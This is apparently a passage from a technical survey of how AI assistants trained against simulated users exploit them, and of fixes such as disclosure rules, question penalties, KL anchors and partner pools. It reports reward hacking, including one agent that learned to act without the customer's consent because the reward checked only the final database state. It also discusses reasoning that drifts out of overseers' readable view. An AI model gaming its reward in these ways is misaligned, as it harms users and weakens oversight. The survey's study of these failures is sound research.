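Measuring task success takes more conversations if different people use each assistant. Distinguishing a 55% success rate from 50% then takes about 1,565 conversations with each assistant. Larger differences take far fewer conversations to detect. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports that training with more varied simulated users raised task success by 23% in live conversations with people. If success rose from 50% to 73%, about 70 conversations with each assistant would be enough.

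## Changing what the simulated user reveals and what is rewarded

Once a developer knows which trait of the simulated user the assistant exploits, the most direct fix is to remove that trait or stop rewarding what the assistant gains from it.

### Rules for what the simulated user reveals

Deng and colleagues made generic questions useless by having the simulated customer refuse to answer them. Li and colleagues required their simulated user to answer only the one point the assistant asks about, in under 20 words, and to ask for a more specific question if the assistant is vague. For example, it answers "Which year?" with "Fiscal year 2019" and "Can you provide more details?" with "What specifically do you need?"

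Such rules stop the exploit they were written to prevent, but they leave others open. In the Lisbon example, the assistant could still ask a checklist of narrow questions about seats, meals, luggage, budget and access, because the simulated traveller answers each one correctly and never loses patience.

Strict rules also give simulated users traits that people lack. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user must reply "That is irrelevant" to any question its background information doesn't cover. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) uses a strict user much like that of Deng and colleagues. A real traveller asked about seats might say, "I don't mind, but I use a wheelchair." An assistant trained only with strict users gets no practice with such replies, so the repair can itself cause narrow coverage.

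A rule also works only if the simulator can follow it. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with two smaller models and trained the assistant again:

| Simulated user | Assistant asked on ambiguous questions | Assistant asked on clear questions | Answer score after asking, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 26.0% | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 85.6% | 22.0% | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 46.2% | 13.0% | 53.6 |

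The smallest model often misstated its goal. When its goal was to find the change from the first quarter to the second and the assistant asked "Which period?", it replied "Fiscal Year 2019". Such a reply doesn't make the correct answer more probable, so a good question earns no reward and the assistant learns to ask fewer questions. In a check of eight conversations, the smallest model's reply matched its goal once, while the 7-billion-parameter model's reply matched every time.

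The check was small and each result comes from one training run, but the drop in how often the assistant asks questions is large. This drop must come from training, because the assistant decides whether to ask its first question before it sees any reply.

### When a stricter user teaches less

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to give emotional support. The simulated user had a hidden aim, such as hearing sincere praise, and a mood score from 0 to 100 that changed after each assistant message. The reward was the final mood score divided by 100.

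They compared this user with a stricter one that never revealed its aim. On a fixed set of supportive replies, the standard user's mood improved 52.4% of the time and the strict user's 33.1%.

| Assistant | Trained with | Score with the standard user | Score with the strict user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before replying | Standard user | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Reasons before replying | Strict user | 66.4 | 44.7 |
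| Replies directly | Standard user | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Replies directly | Strict user | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the strict user produced worse assistants even when they were tested with the strict user. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a weak assistant too little feedback to discover what works. Feedback can also be scarce when training compares attempts in groups of five, because the assistant learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. This happens in 17% of groups if each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and in 77% if each succeeds 5% of the time.

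Emotional support is a different task from finding out a missing budget. The strict user also scored the assistant, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the user's reserve from the effect of harsh scoring. Still, the result is a reason to check before training that the assistant sometimes succeeds with a strict user.

### A price for questions and words

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, changed the reward as well as the rules. Although the title mentions self-play, this method from Google trains only the assistant and keeps the simulated user fixed. Both start as the same model, Gemma 2 9B.

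The simulated user receives an ambiguous question and its intended meaning. For example, "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" could refer to the men's team or the women's. The assistant has three permitted actions: ask a clarifying question, give one answer, or give an answer for each of several meanings. It may ask only one question per conversation. The simulated user picks the part of the assistant's answer that fits the intended meaning, and the software compares it with the correct answer:

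reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the assistant's answer

Accuracy ranges from 0 to 100. The penalty for each question, α, is 0, 2 or 20, and the penalty for each word, β, is 0.1, 0.7 or 5. The assistant receives both values as input, so a single model can learn to behave differently under each combination.

Suppose that the two meanings are equally likely and that the assistant gets the number right 30% of the time once it knows which team the user means. One answer takes one word, and an answer for both teams takes eight. The expected accuracy is 15 for a guess and 30 for the other two choices:

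| Price of a question | Price of a word | Guess | Ask, then answer | Answer for both teams | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 23 | −10 | Ask |
| 20 | 0.1 | 14.9 | 9.9 | 29.2 | Answer for both |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 | −10 | Guess |

The assistant trains in three rounds. In each, it holds many conversations and then learns to imitate the best ones. Choosing these by reward alone would favour lucky guesses, because a correct guess gets full credit for accuracy without the penalty for asking a clarifying question. The software therefore takes each sequence of actions, such as asking and then giving one answer, and averages its reward over all the meanings of the user's question. It selects the sequence with the highest average, then keeps the best conversation that used that sequence for each meaning.

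After one round, the average reward on ambiguous trivia questions was 2.0 with this selection and −11.5 without it. On questions about financial documents, the difference was only about one point.

### What the method blocks and what it leaves open

Before selecting a sequence, the software discards conversations with very low accuracy and those in which more than half of the words in the user's final answer don't appear in the assistant's. The second filter catches cases where the simulated user ignores a useless answer and supplies its own, which would reward the assistant for the useless answer. This filter removed 3% to 5% of conversations.

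| Part of the method | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer only the question | Revealing the full meaning on request | Leaks when the simulator disobeys |
| Price per question | Questions that gain less than they cost | Generic questions that draw out a lot |
| Limit of one question | Asking "Anything else?" repeatedly | One such question, if the simulator answers it |
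| Price per word | Listing every possible answer | Long lists when words are cheap |
| Filter on the final answer | Credit for an answer the simulator supplied | Leaks in reply to a question |
| Averaging over meanings | Lucky guesses | A trick that works for every meaning |

The last two rows matter most for exploitation. If the simulated user leaked its full meaning in reply to a generic question, the conversation would pass the filter, and the same question would work equally well for every meaning. Keeping the best conversation of each type could even favour leaks, since they tend to raise accuracy. Berant and colleagues checked by hand whether the simulated user followed its instructions and found its behaviour satisfactory, but they don't report how often it leaked.

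The accuracy filter may also weaken the protection against guessing. It runs before the averaging, so it can remove wrong answers that should count against guessing. In the first round, it discarded 66% of trivia conversations.

The trained assistant nevertheless did much better than the same model with instructions alone:

| Ambiguous questions | Reward before training | Reward after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Asked before | Asked after |
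|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −34.5 | 6.6 | 16.2 | 19.9 | 67% | 40% |
| Financial documents | 11.5 | 54.3 | 55.3 | 65.7 | 18% | 43% |

The trained assistant also asked questions less often when asking carried a penalty. On trivia, it asked in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty and in 18% when the penalty was 20 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only instructions, asked more often as the penalty rose. The trained assistant also adjusted sensibly to penalties not used in training.

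Simpler methods achieved part of the gain. On ambiguous trivia, a model trained only to give direct answers scored 3.6, not far below 6.6. The advantage was clearer on financial documents, where the best simple strategy, always asking, scored 45.5. All of these tests used simulated users. Replacing the simulator with Gemma 3 4B gave similar results, but that model comes from the same developer as the original simulator and may behave similarly.

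### A price is only a guess about patience

The assistant can respond correctly to a penalty and still annoy people if the penalty is set wrong. Berant and colleagues assume that someone supplies the penalties, and leave inferring them from users to future work.

One way to estimate the right price is to ask how often people give up. Suppose a question makes a person leave with probability h, and a conversation they leave earns nothing. If accuracy is A without a question and B after one, asking is worthwhile when

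(1 − h) × B > A, or h < 1 − A / B

When the researchers forced the untrained assistant to ask about ambiguous financial questions, its accuracy rose from 52.3 to 62.7. Asking would therefore improve accuracy overall as long as fewer than one person in six gave up. For trivia, where accuracy rose from 14.3 to 16.3, the limit is about one in eight.

In this calculation, asking a question lowers the expected score by h × B, where h is the probability that the user gives up. If one person in ten gives up, the score drops by 6.3 points on the financial task but only 1.6 on trivia. A fixed penalty for asking can't be right for both tasks, and h can't be measured with a simulated user that never leaves.

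Li and colleagues give a bonus or penalty for asking, depending on whether a training question is labeled ambiguous or clear, rather than penalizing every clarifying question. Raising both from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced the rate of asking on ambiguous questions from 87% to 79%, despite the larger bonus. The labels show whether a question has several meanings, but not whether a person would rather clarify it or accept a reasonable guess.

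### Withholding part of the reply

A developer can also make an over-helpful simulated user less informative by removing parts of its replies. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each sentence after the user's opening message a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with the word "inaudible". The simulated user's own record kept the full text, and its goal and knowledge stayed the same. This isolates the effect of missing information better than switching simulators, which changes many traits at once.

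They tested agents on τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. These are the success rates for the larger of their two models, with 4 billion parameters:

| Replies in training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% missing | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

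Training with missing sentences brought no clear benefit, even with users whose sentences went missing. Asking more often did not clearly help either. A warning that replies might be incomplete made the ToolWOZ agent ask five times as often after a lost sentence, but changed its success by less than two points.

The timing of a question mattered more. The researchers copied 150 conversations at points where a useful detail seemed to have disappeared, then continued each one in several ways. Restoring the lost text raised the reward by 11.0 points. A single request to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, while a request after every lost sentence recovered 12%. A later check found labelling errors. In the 105 correctly labelled cases, the single request recovered 25%.

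A bonus for asking about missing information did not improve success. More than a third of these bonuses went to routine questions.

Their own method, STAGPO, changes which messages receive credit. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to fill the gap. STAGPO then compares messages that agents wrote in matching situations, so a useful question can earn more credit than the rest of its conversation. With 40% of sentences missing, STAGPO raised the larger model's success on ToolWOZ from 74.8% to 81.5%. That model was trained only once, but the smaller one also improved, from 72.0% to 76.8%.

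Missing replies also exposed a loophole in the τ²-bench reward, which checks only the final state of the database. When the customer's "yes" to a proposed action went missing, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with full replies, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward had never penalised acting without consent, so the agent had learned to go ahead without it.

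Real omissions are harder to notice than these, because the agent can see from the word "inaudible" that something is missing but gets no such sign when a traveller forgets to mention a wheelchair.

### Revising the simulated user during training

*EAU* automates the search for loopholes. Its supervising program, by default Claude Opus 5 working as a coding agent, can change the simulated user, the reward, and the training settings while training continues.

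The method was tested on ColBench, where an agent must write a program from an incomplete description. A language model played the user in half of the training conversations, and a rule-based program with adjustable settings did so in the rest. The record of these settings shows how easily a disclosure rule can go wrong:

| Setting | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal up to three facts per reply instead of one | Long replies gave away the reference solution | Reversed |
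| Volunteer facts more often | Success rose, but the rate of questions fell from 40% to 26% | Reversed |
| Limit the number of facts revealed | Repeated facts did not count towards the limit | No repair recorded |
| Hide facts about the shape of the result | The leak came through a different kind of fact | No repair recorded |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would have kept the second change, even though under it the agent learned to wait for information instead of asking for it.

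In the final test, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, the agent solved 60.0% of ColBench tasks, compared with 20.0% for ordinary training and 43.9% for the best earlier method. The improvement on τ²-bench was smaller, from 18.5% to 21.5%.

It isn't clear how much the changes to the simulated user contributed. Using the half-and-half mix without the supervisor raised ColBench success only from 20.0% to 21.3%, which is within the variation between tests. The supervisor also revised rewards, fixed software bugs and had up to five training runs to learn what worked. It based its changes only on training conversations, so it could notice that the agent had stopped asking questions, but not that a person would have answered differently from the simulated user.

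## Anchoring the assistant to human language

Even with stricter simulated users and better rewards, the assistant can still change its language as long as the new wording earns reward. An *anchor* is any training method that limits this freedom by keeping the assistant close to human language or to its starting model. Researchers designed most anchors to stop programs from inventing a private code. Many anchors stop one kind of language drift but barely affect another.

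### Form and meaning in a translation game

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela measured drift with a translation game, which let them compare each message with a human translation. One model translated French photo captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had first learned from translated talks. The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German caption. The second model also kept learning during the game, so nothing in the reward kept the messages between them in English.

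They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the translated talks | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the German writer learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, reward for the German alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| The same, plus a reward for fitting the photograph | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| The same, plus a reward for probable English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
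| Both extra rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When only the German was rewarded, the English score fell by more than half while the German improved. One English writer used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child", although no training text connected the two words. For one of these captions, its partner still produced the correct German sentence, with "Kind" for child.

The reward for probable English came from a separate language model trained on Wikipedia. This reward mainly improved the form of the English. For an old man in a black jacket, the English writer now sent "a old man in a jacket", and the German also left out the colour. The language model had access to neither the French caption nor the photograph, so it scored common sentences above accurate but rarer ones. It also favoured stray quotation marks, which are frequent in the text such models are trained on.

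To protect meaning, Lee and colleagues added a model that scores how well a caption fits a photograph. This raised the English score by two points, and they no longer found swaps like "punk" for "child". Training the language model on captions instead of Wikipedia raised the English score even more, from 21.6 to 25.1, and adding the photograph brought it to 26.2.

For an assistant that asks questions, a frozen reader could serve the same purpose as the photograph. The reader would receive only the question and name the detail it requests, so the assistant would gain little by using "Any preferences?" as a code for asking about the budget.

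### Returning to human examples

Another anchor keeps showing the programs human examples while they train for reward. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, call this supervised self-play. Training either alternates between the two kinds of update or minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = task loss + α × imitation loss

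A larger α holds the programs closer to the human examples.

Lowe and colleagues found that human examples help most when they come before any joint training. Suppose the listener in the signalling game with a ball, a cup and a key has already learned a private code, in which "cup" means the ball, "key" means the cup and "ball" means the key. A human example then teaches it that "ball" means the ball. Two words now mean the ball and none means the key, so the code no longer works. If the example comes first, joint training only has to settle the other two words, which leaves two possible codes instead of six. The researchers saw the same problem in a game with ten words.

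In a game with English captions, programs that imitated people first and then trained only for reward did much worse than programs that kept returning to human examples. When training alternated between imitation and joint training, success with an English speaker usually fell after each block of joint training and rose again after the next block of imitation. The differences between alternating schedules were small.

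This anchor protects both form and meaning when the human examples resemble the task, but it can fail when they don't. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeated the translation game with talks as the human examples and captions as the task. After about 150,000 training steps, the English suddenly collapsed, just as the updates for imitation and for reward began to pull the model in opposite directions. A larger α delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and it lowered the German score. A developer who anchors a travel assistant to general web text may face a similar conflict.

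### Short lessons from a temporary teacher

Seeded iterated learning needs human examples only at the start. In their earlier paper on this method, Lu and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. Copy the current program, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher with its partner for task reward, but only briefly.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many tasks.
4. Train the student to imitate these messages, again briefly, and let the partner adapt to the student.

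During the short imitation, the student picks up the teacher's regular habits but misses many of its odd new ones. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. When the researchers stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary joint training, the English deteriorated quickly while the German kept improving.

In the translation game, joint training without an anchor raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level. Supervised self-play could preserve the English score slightly better, but with a heavy weight on imitation, its German score was 3.6 points below that of iterated learning.

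Iterated learning improved the form of the English more than its meaning. The English became more probable, but a program that used it to find the right photograph did no better than before. The students also became worse at predicting human translations because they never saw human text again. The follow-up study therefore trained the teacher on human examples as well as for reward, while the student still only imitated the teacher. This combination avoided the late collapse and ended with the best English score of the methods compared.

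Elastic Reset, a 2023 method, works on the model's weights instead of its messages. It keeps a running average of the weights during training. At intervals, it replaces the model with this average, then restarts the average from the original model. In a small translation game, it achieved higher reward with less drift than earlier methods.

A simpler version averages the weights of the starting model and the trained model once, after training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tested this on language models trained from human preferences. As their reward rose, the models got worse at translation and reading comprehension. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and lost ability than nearly all the alternatives, which included a moving average during training. But averaging partly undoes everything the model learned in training, including how to ask useful new questions.

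### Several tasks that share the same words

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) keeps the meaning of messages from drifting by having speakers with different tasks share one listener. In the paper's simplest game, a speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The listener pushes a button, and the pair earns a reward for red after a triangle or blue after a square.

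Let s be the probability that the speaker sends the correct message in English, and l the probability that the listener follows its English meaning. Training changes them at these rates:

change in s = l − 0.5

change in l = s − 0.5

Suppose the listener understands English fairly well, at l = 0.6, but the speaker starts badly, at s = 0.3. Then s rises at a rate of 0.1 while l falls at 0.2. l drops below 0.5 before s can rise above it, and from then on both fall to zero. The pair ends up earning full reward with "push red" meaning blue. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever s + l starts below 1.

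A second task, added to the first, requires the opposite buttons and has its own speaker but the same listener. Both speakers start with the same habits, so for a triangle each sends "push red" 30% of the time and "push blue" 70% of the time. "Push red" is correct in the first task and "push blue" in the second, so the first speaker starts at s = 0.3 and the second at s = 0.7. Their pulls on the listener, −0.2 and +0.2, cancel, so each speaker adapts to what the listener already understands. The proof shows that a listener that starts above 0.5 then keeps the English meanings, whatever habits the two speakers share at the start. The proof covers only this game, with two messages and very simple programs.

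Another test of the idea used a strategy game where the speaker chose from 500 instructions written by people, so only the meanings could drift. After training on one version of the game, the listener sometimes built spearmen when told to build swordsmen, possibly because spearmen are slightly stronger. Training on three versions reduced such errors by about a third.

With a new speaker that imitated people, the listener trained on one version won 48.4% of games and the listener trained on three won 60.7%. But the second listener had played three times as many games. When the first listener received the same amount of training, it won 59.2%. Across four new speakers, matching the amount of training reduced the advantage from 12–15 percentage points to 1.5–4. Most of the apparent benefit of training on three versions may therefore come from additional practice.

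Training on varied tasks makes it harder for the assistant and the simulator to give phrases private meanings. An assistant that handles trips, insurance claims and recipes can't easily use "Any preferences?" to mean "What is your budget?" in all of them. Variety protects much less against exploitation. An over-helpful simulator reveals details in reply to "Anything else?" whatever the task, so training on many tasks would reward that question in all of them.

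### Choosing among a frozen model's sentences

Re-ranking leaves the sentence-writing part of the assistant unchanged. Lazaridou and colleagues had a frozen captioning model write 20 candidate descriptions of a picture. A second, trainable part chose one of them to help a listener tell the picture from a similar one. The best version scored each candidate by multiplying the estimated probability that the listener would pick the right picture by the captioning model's probability for the sentence.

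They also compared re-ranking with a KL penalty and with continued imitation of human captions. People made 400 choices for each speaker:

| Speaker | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, without starting from English | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model without task reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model trained on reward, no anchor | 82% | 62% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
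| Reward and light imitation of captions | 94% | 71% |
| Reward and heavier imitation of captions | 90% | 69% |
| Re-ranking, best version | 83% | 86% |

Every method that changed the captioning model's weights made it less useful to people than it had been before reward training. The KL penalty recovered 7 of the 16 points lost without an anchor. It restored fluency almost completely but meaning much less well, and one of the resulting sentences said that Mike was sitting on the tent when he was not. Trained with a fixed listener instead, the penalised speaker reached 75% with people, still slightly below the captioning model before reward training.

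Re-ranking largely preserves form and meaning, because a frozen model writes every sentence. Use can still drift, as it did when the speaker and listener gave "Mike has a hat" an extra meaning. The method also needs a good sentence among the candidates. Suppose the frozen model asks about step-free access 2% of the time and "Anything else?" 10% of the time. With 20 candidates, the chance that at least one asks about access is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, compared with 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, for "Anything else?" The re-ranker would often be choosing from a set that includes the generic question but not the useful one. Lazaridou and colleagues expect similar trouble with general language models, whose sentences may not fit the task at all.

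### The KL penalty in current training

These experiments date from when programs had small vocabularies and imperfect English. A current assistant starts from a fluent language model, and the usual anchor is a KL penalty for moving away from that model or a later version of it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this penalty as part of the standard method for training on human preferences. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls it a key ingredient in training models to reason. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for materials science, uses it to prevent damaged language and "exploitative outputs".

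*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) gives the common form of the objective:

objective = average reward − β × KL

KL = average of log [P(text | trained model) / P(text | starting model)]

The average runs over text that the trained model writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible policy, then

P(text | trained model) = P(text | starting model) × exp(reward / β) / Z

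where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each text keeps its starting probability as a handicap or an advantage, and reward multiplies it.

Suppose the starting assistant asks a targeted question 90% of the time and a generic one 10% of the time. An over-helpful simulator gives an average reward of 0.5 for targeted questions and 0.9 for generic ones. With β at 0.5, the weights are 0.9 × exp(1) = 2.45 and 0.1 × exp(1.8) = 0.60, so the generic share is 0.60 / 3.05, or about 20%. With β at 0.1, the generic share is about 86%.

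A strong penalty would seem to solve the problem, but it restrains useful changes too. Suppose that in another situation the assistant asks about step-free access only 2% of the time, and that asking also raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.9:

| β | Share of generic questions, starting at 10% | Share of access questions, starting at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 53% |
| 0.04 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

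The penalty depends on how common a question was at the start, regardless of whether the question is good or bad. In this example, no β both allows the useful question and blocks the exploit.

Published values of β can be very small. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.001 when training a language model on school mathematics. It used 0.04 in other experiments, where the penalty kept a program trained from scratch close to a recent copy of itself. This stabilised training but did not anchor the program to human language. Such values are hard to compare because rewards have different scales and training usually stops before it reaches the best possible policy. *CatalyticMLLM* also divides the penalty by the number of tokens in the text, which makes the same β much weaker for long texts.

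Some training has no such anchor. *SPS* (2026) describes GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, as one of the most widely used methods for language models, and writes GRPO's objective without a KL term. A developer therefore has to check whether training includes a KL penalty and what the penalty compares the assistant with.

The comparison model can also change during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* updates it regularly and finds that models can then move far from their starting point without losing quality. Those experiments used fixed data. With a simulator, an update could build an exploit into the comparison model. If the policy with 86% generic questions becomes the new comparison model, the same calculation with β at 0.1 gives 99.7% generic questions after the next round of training.

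### Why a fluent exploit costs little

If an assistant switches entirely to one sentence with a starting probability of p, the KL is log(1/p). For a generic question with a probability of 10%, this is 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, so always asking that question gets a reward of 0.9 − 0.23 = 0.67. The starting mixture has no penalty but gets only 0.54, so the assistant still gains by using the exploit.

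A string of gibberish might have a starting probability of one in a billion. Its KL is then 20.7 and its penalty 2.07, so its total is negative even if the simulator gives it the full reward of 1. The same penalty barely affects "Anything else?"

Other anchors have the same weakness, because people say such sentences too. Shop assistants often ask "Anything else?", so human examples contain the question, a language model rates it as probable, and a frozen model will often generate it as a candidate. None of these anchors contains information about how a real traveller would reply.

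Changing that reply in the simulator works much better in this example. With β at 0.1, lowering the reward for generic questions from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces their share from 86% to about 0.2%. An anchor can then help keep the assistant's targeted questions readable.

### Whether less drift means less reward

Language drift still occurs in current models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Sullivan and Koller are mainly concerned about drift in the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which developers may want to read to check what the model is doing.

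When training rewards only a correct final answer, drift from human language provably has no upper limit, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning is in clear English or an unreadable code. Imitation training limits drift because it keeps pulling the model towards a fixed set of texts. The proof concerns how far a model could drift under each kind of training, not how far it usually does.

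A further theorem says that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. To see how much this implies, one needs their measure of drift, which averages the following over prompts:

drift = Σ P(text | people) × log [P(text | people) / P(text | model)]

The sum covers every combination of reasoning and answer. It becomes large when the model almost never writes something that people sometimes write, even if it is a wrong answer.

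Suppose that people and a model write exactly the same reasoning, and that people then give the right answer 90% of the time, whatever the reasoning. The model's only change is to answer correctly more often:

| Model's right answers | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |

Drift grows without limit as the model approaches perfection, even though its reasoning stays exactly the same. Limiting drift to 0.37 would lose at most a thousandth of the possible reward. The theorem still holds here, but the loss is too small to matter. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they don't know how steeply reward falls in practice, and that the drift may be entirely in the answers.

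They reply that some tasks are too hard for people. If a model kept people's mistaken reasoning but reached correct answers, the words in that reasoning must have changed meaning. This is a fair point when human reasoning is almost always wrong, but the model could also write the rare correct human argument more often. Their measure would count this as drift, even though anyone who could follow the argument before still could.

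Their experiments give some evidence of real drift. They trained each of three small models on school mathematics ten times, five by imitation and five by rewarding correct answers. Other small models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed the answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, solutions from reward training were harder to follow than those from imitation, even between versions of similar accuracy. Qwen showed almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, so Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour, though three models and one dataset are little evidence for that explanation.

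Llama models trained with rewards in separate runs also had more trouble following one another's solutions than Llama models trained by imitation did, and the same was true of Gemma. This resembles the private codes of pairs that trained apart, although these models trained without a partner.

The experiments did not test whether limiting drift lowers reward. To support the claim that it does, Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1, where a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning easier to read but harmed performance. In the translation game, by contrast, anchors for form and meaning raised the German score from 24.5 to 27.9. Both results can be right, because the theorem concerns the best possible model, while an anchor can help training find a better model than it otherwise would.

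The theorems also leave out the simulated user, since they describe only a prompt, some reasoning and an answer. An assistant's question has to get a useful reply, so its wording affects the reward in a way that unread reasoning does not. This favours readable questions only if the partner needs them to be readable, and the frozen answering program of Cogswell and colleagues gave useful replies to gibberish. A simulated user that asks the assistant to rephrase anything unclear would do more to keep the questions readable, but the assistant's private reasoning could still drift.

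## Training with many or changing partners

An anchor restricts the assistant's wording, but it still allows a question as ordinary as "Anything else?" A *partner pool*, a set of different simulated users or earlier versions of one, changes the reward for asking it. A trick that works on one partner brings little reward if most of the others don't respond to it.

In the earlier Lisbon calculation, where a new detail earns 1 point and each question loses 0.1, three generic questions earn 2.7 with an over-helpful traveller and three targeted ones earn 1.5. Suppose the pool also contains four travellers who answer generic questions with "No, that's all". Generic questions then get a new detail one time in five and earn 3 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.3 on average, while targeted questions still earn 1.5. Generic questions score higher only if more than 60% of the pool is over-helpful.

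Like held-out partners, the partners in the pool have to differ in the trait that matters, which here is whether they volunteer details. If all five do, the assistant still earns 2.7 by asking generic questions.

### Several partners in a guessing game

Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, tried this on the photograph-guessing game of Das and colleagues. They used the same gradual switch from imitation to reward, but found that a single pair of bots still drifted away from English. Their example is the question "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" and the answer "you couldn't be late teens, his".

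Their remedy was to train one asking bot with three answering bots, or three asking bots with one answering bot. All of them had first learned to imitate human dialogues. For each batch of photographs, the software picked one of the three at random, ran ten rounds of questions and answers, and updated both bots in the conversation. Afterwards, 61 people ranked dialogues from four systems, with 1 as the best rank and 4 as the worst:

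| Training | Relevance of questions | Grammar of questions | Relevance of answers | Grammar of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.97 | 2.16 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| Reward, one pair | 3.57 | 3.67 | 3.77 | 3.75 |
| Reward, one asking bot and three answering bots | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| Reward, three asking bots and one answering bot | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.84 | 1.98 |

The extra partners restored the language to about the quality that imitation alone produced. Lighter training may partly explain this, since each of the three bots in a group took part in only a third of the conversations. But the lone asking bot with three partners took part in all of them, and people still ranked its questions far above those of an asking bot trained with one partner.

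The raters only read the dialogues, so the study doesn't show whether the questions would have worked on people. Training with a group of answering bots also doesn't rule out a private code, because all three learned from the same asking bot and could have picked up the same habits from it.

In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and they give hints about colour or rank so that the group can play its cards in the right order. A perfect game scores 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained two groups of four agents, pairing agents at random within each group. Agents scored about 23.5 within their own group and 20 with the other group. The score across groups stayed high mainly because the agents seldom used colour hints, which had different meanings in the two groups. The researchers also found the agents hard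 for people to play with.

### Shuffling the labels

Hu and colleagues' main method, *other-play*, varies the labels in the game instead of the partners. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers look alike and give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9.

In a game where two agents are paid only if they choose the same lever, nine identical levers pay 1 and a tenth pays 0.9. Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1. When agents from different pairs play together, they match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Other-play shuffles the nine identical levers separately for each agent during training, so the pair can't agree on a particular one. Both agents learn to choose the lever that pays 0.9, and so does every other pair trained this way.

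In general, the method looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ that maximise

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the expected reward and φ is any relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged.

Other-play discourages arbitrary conventions, but it can't identify which convention people use. In the signalling game with a ball, a cup and a key, shuffling the three words would make every code, including English, succeed one time in three.

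In Hanabi, the interchangeable labels are the five colours. Hu and colleagues' basic agents scored 24.0 with their training partners and 2.5 with agents from other training runs. Other-play raised the second score to 15.3. Training the agents to also predict which cards were safe to play or discard raised that score to 17.7 without other-play and 22.1 with it.

They then asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an other-play bot and one with a leading self-play bot, which had trained only with itself. People scored 15.75 on average with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The researchers had downloaded the self-play bot rather than training it themselves, so other differences between the bots may have contributed to the gap.

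Other-play also leaves some conventions in place. One agent trained this way used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that works however the colours are shuffled. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem is general. Several solutions can score equally well under other-play and still be incompatible with each other, and the method has no consistent way to choose between them.

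### Partners of different skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, built a pool in two stages, a method they call *fictitious co-play*:

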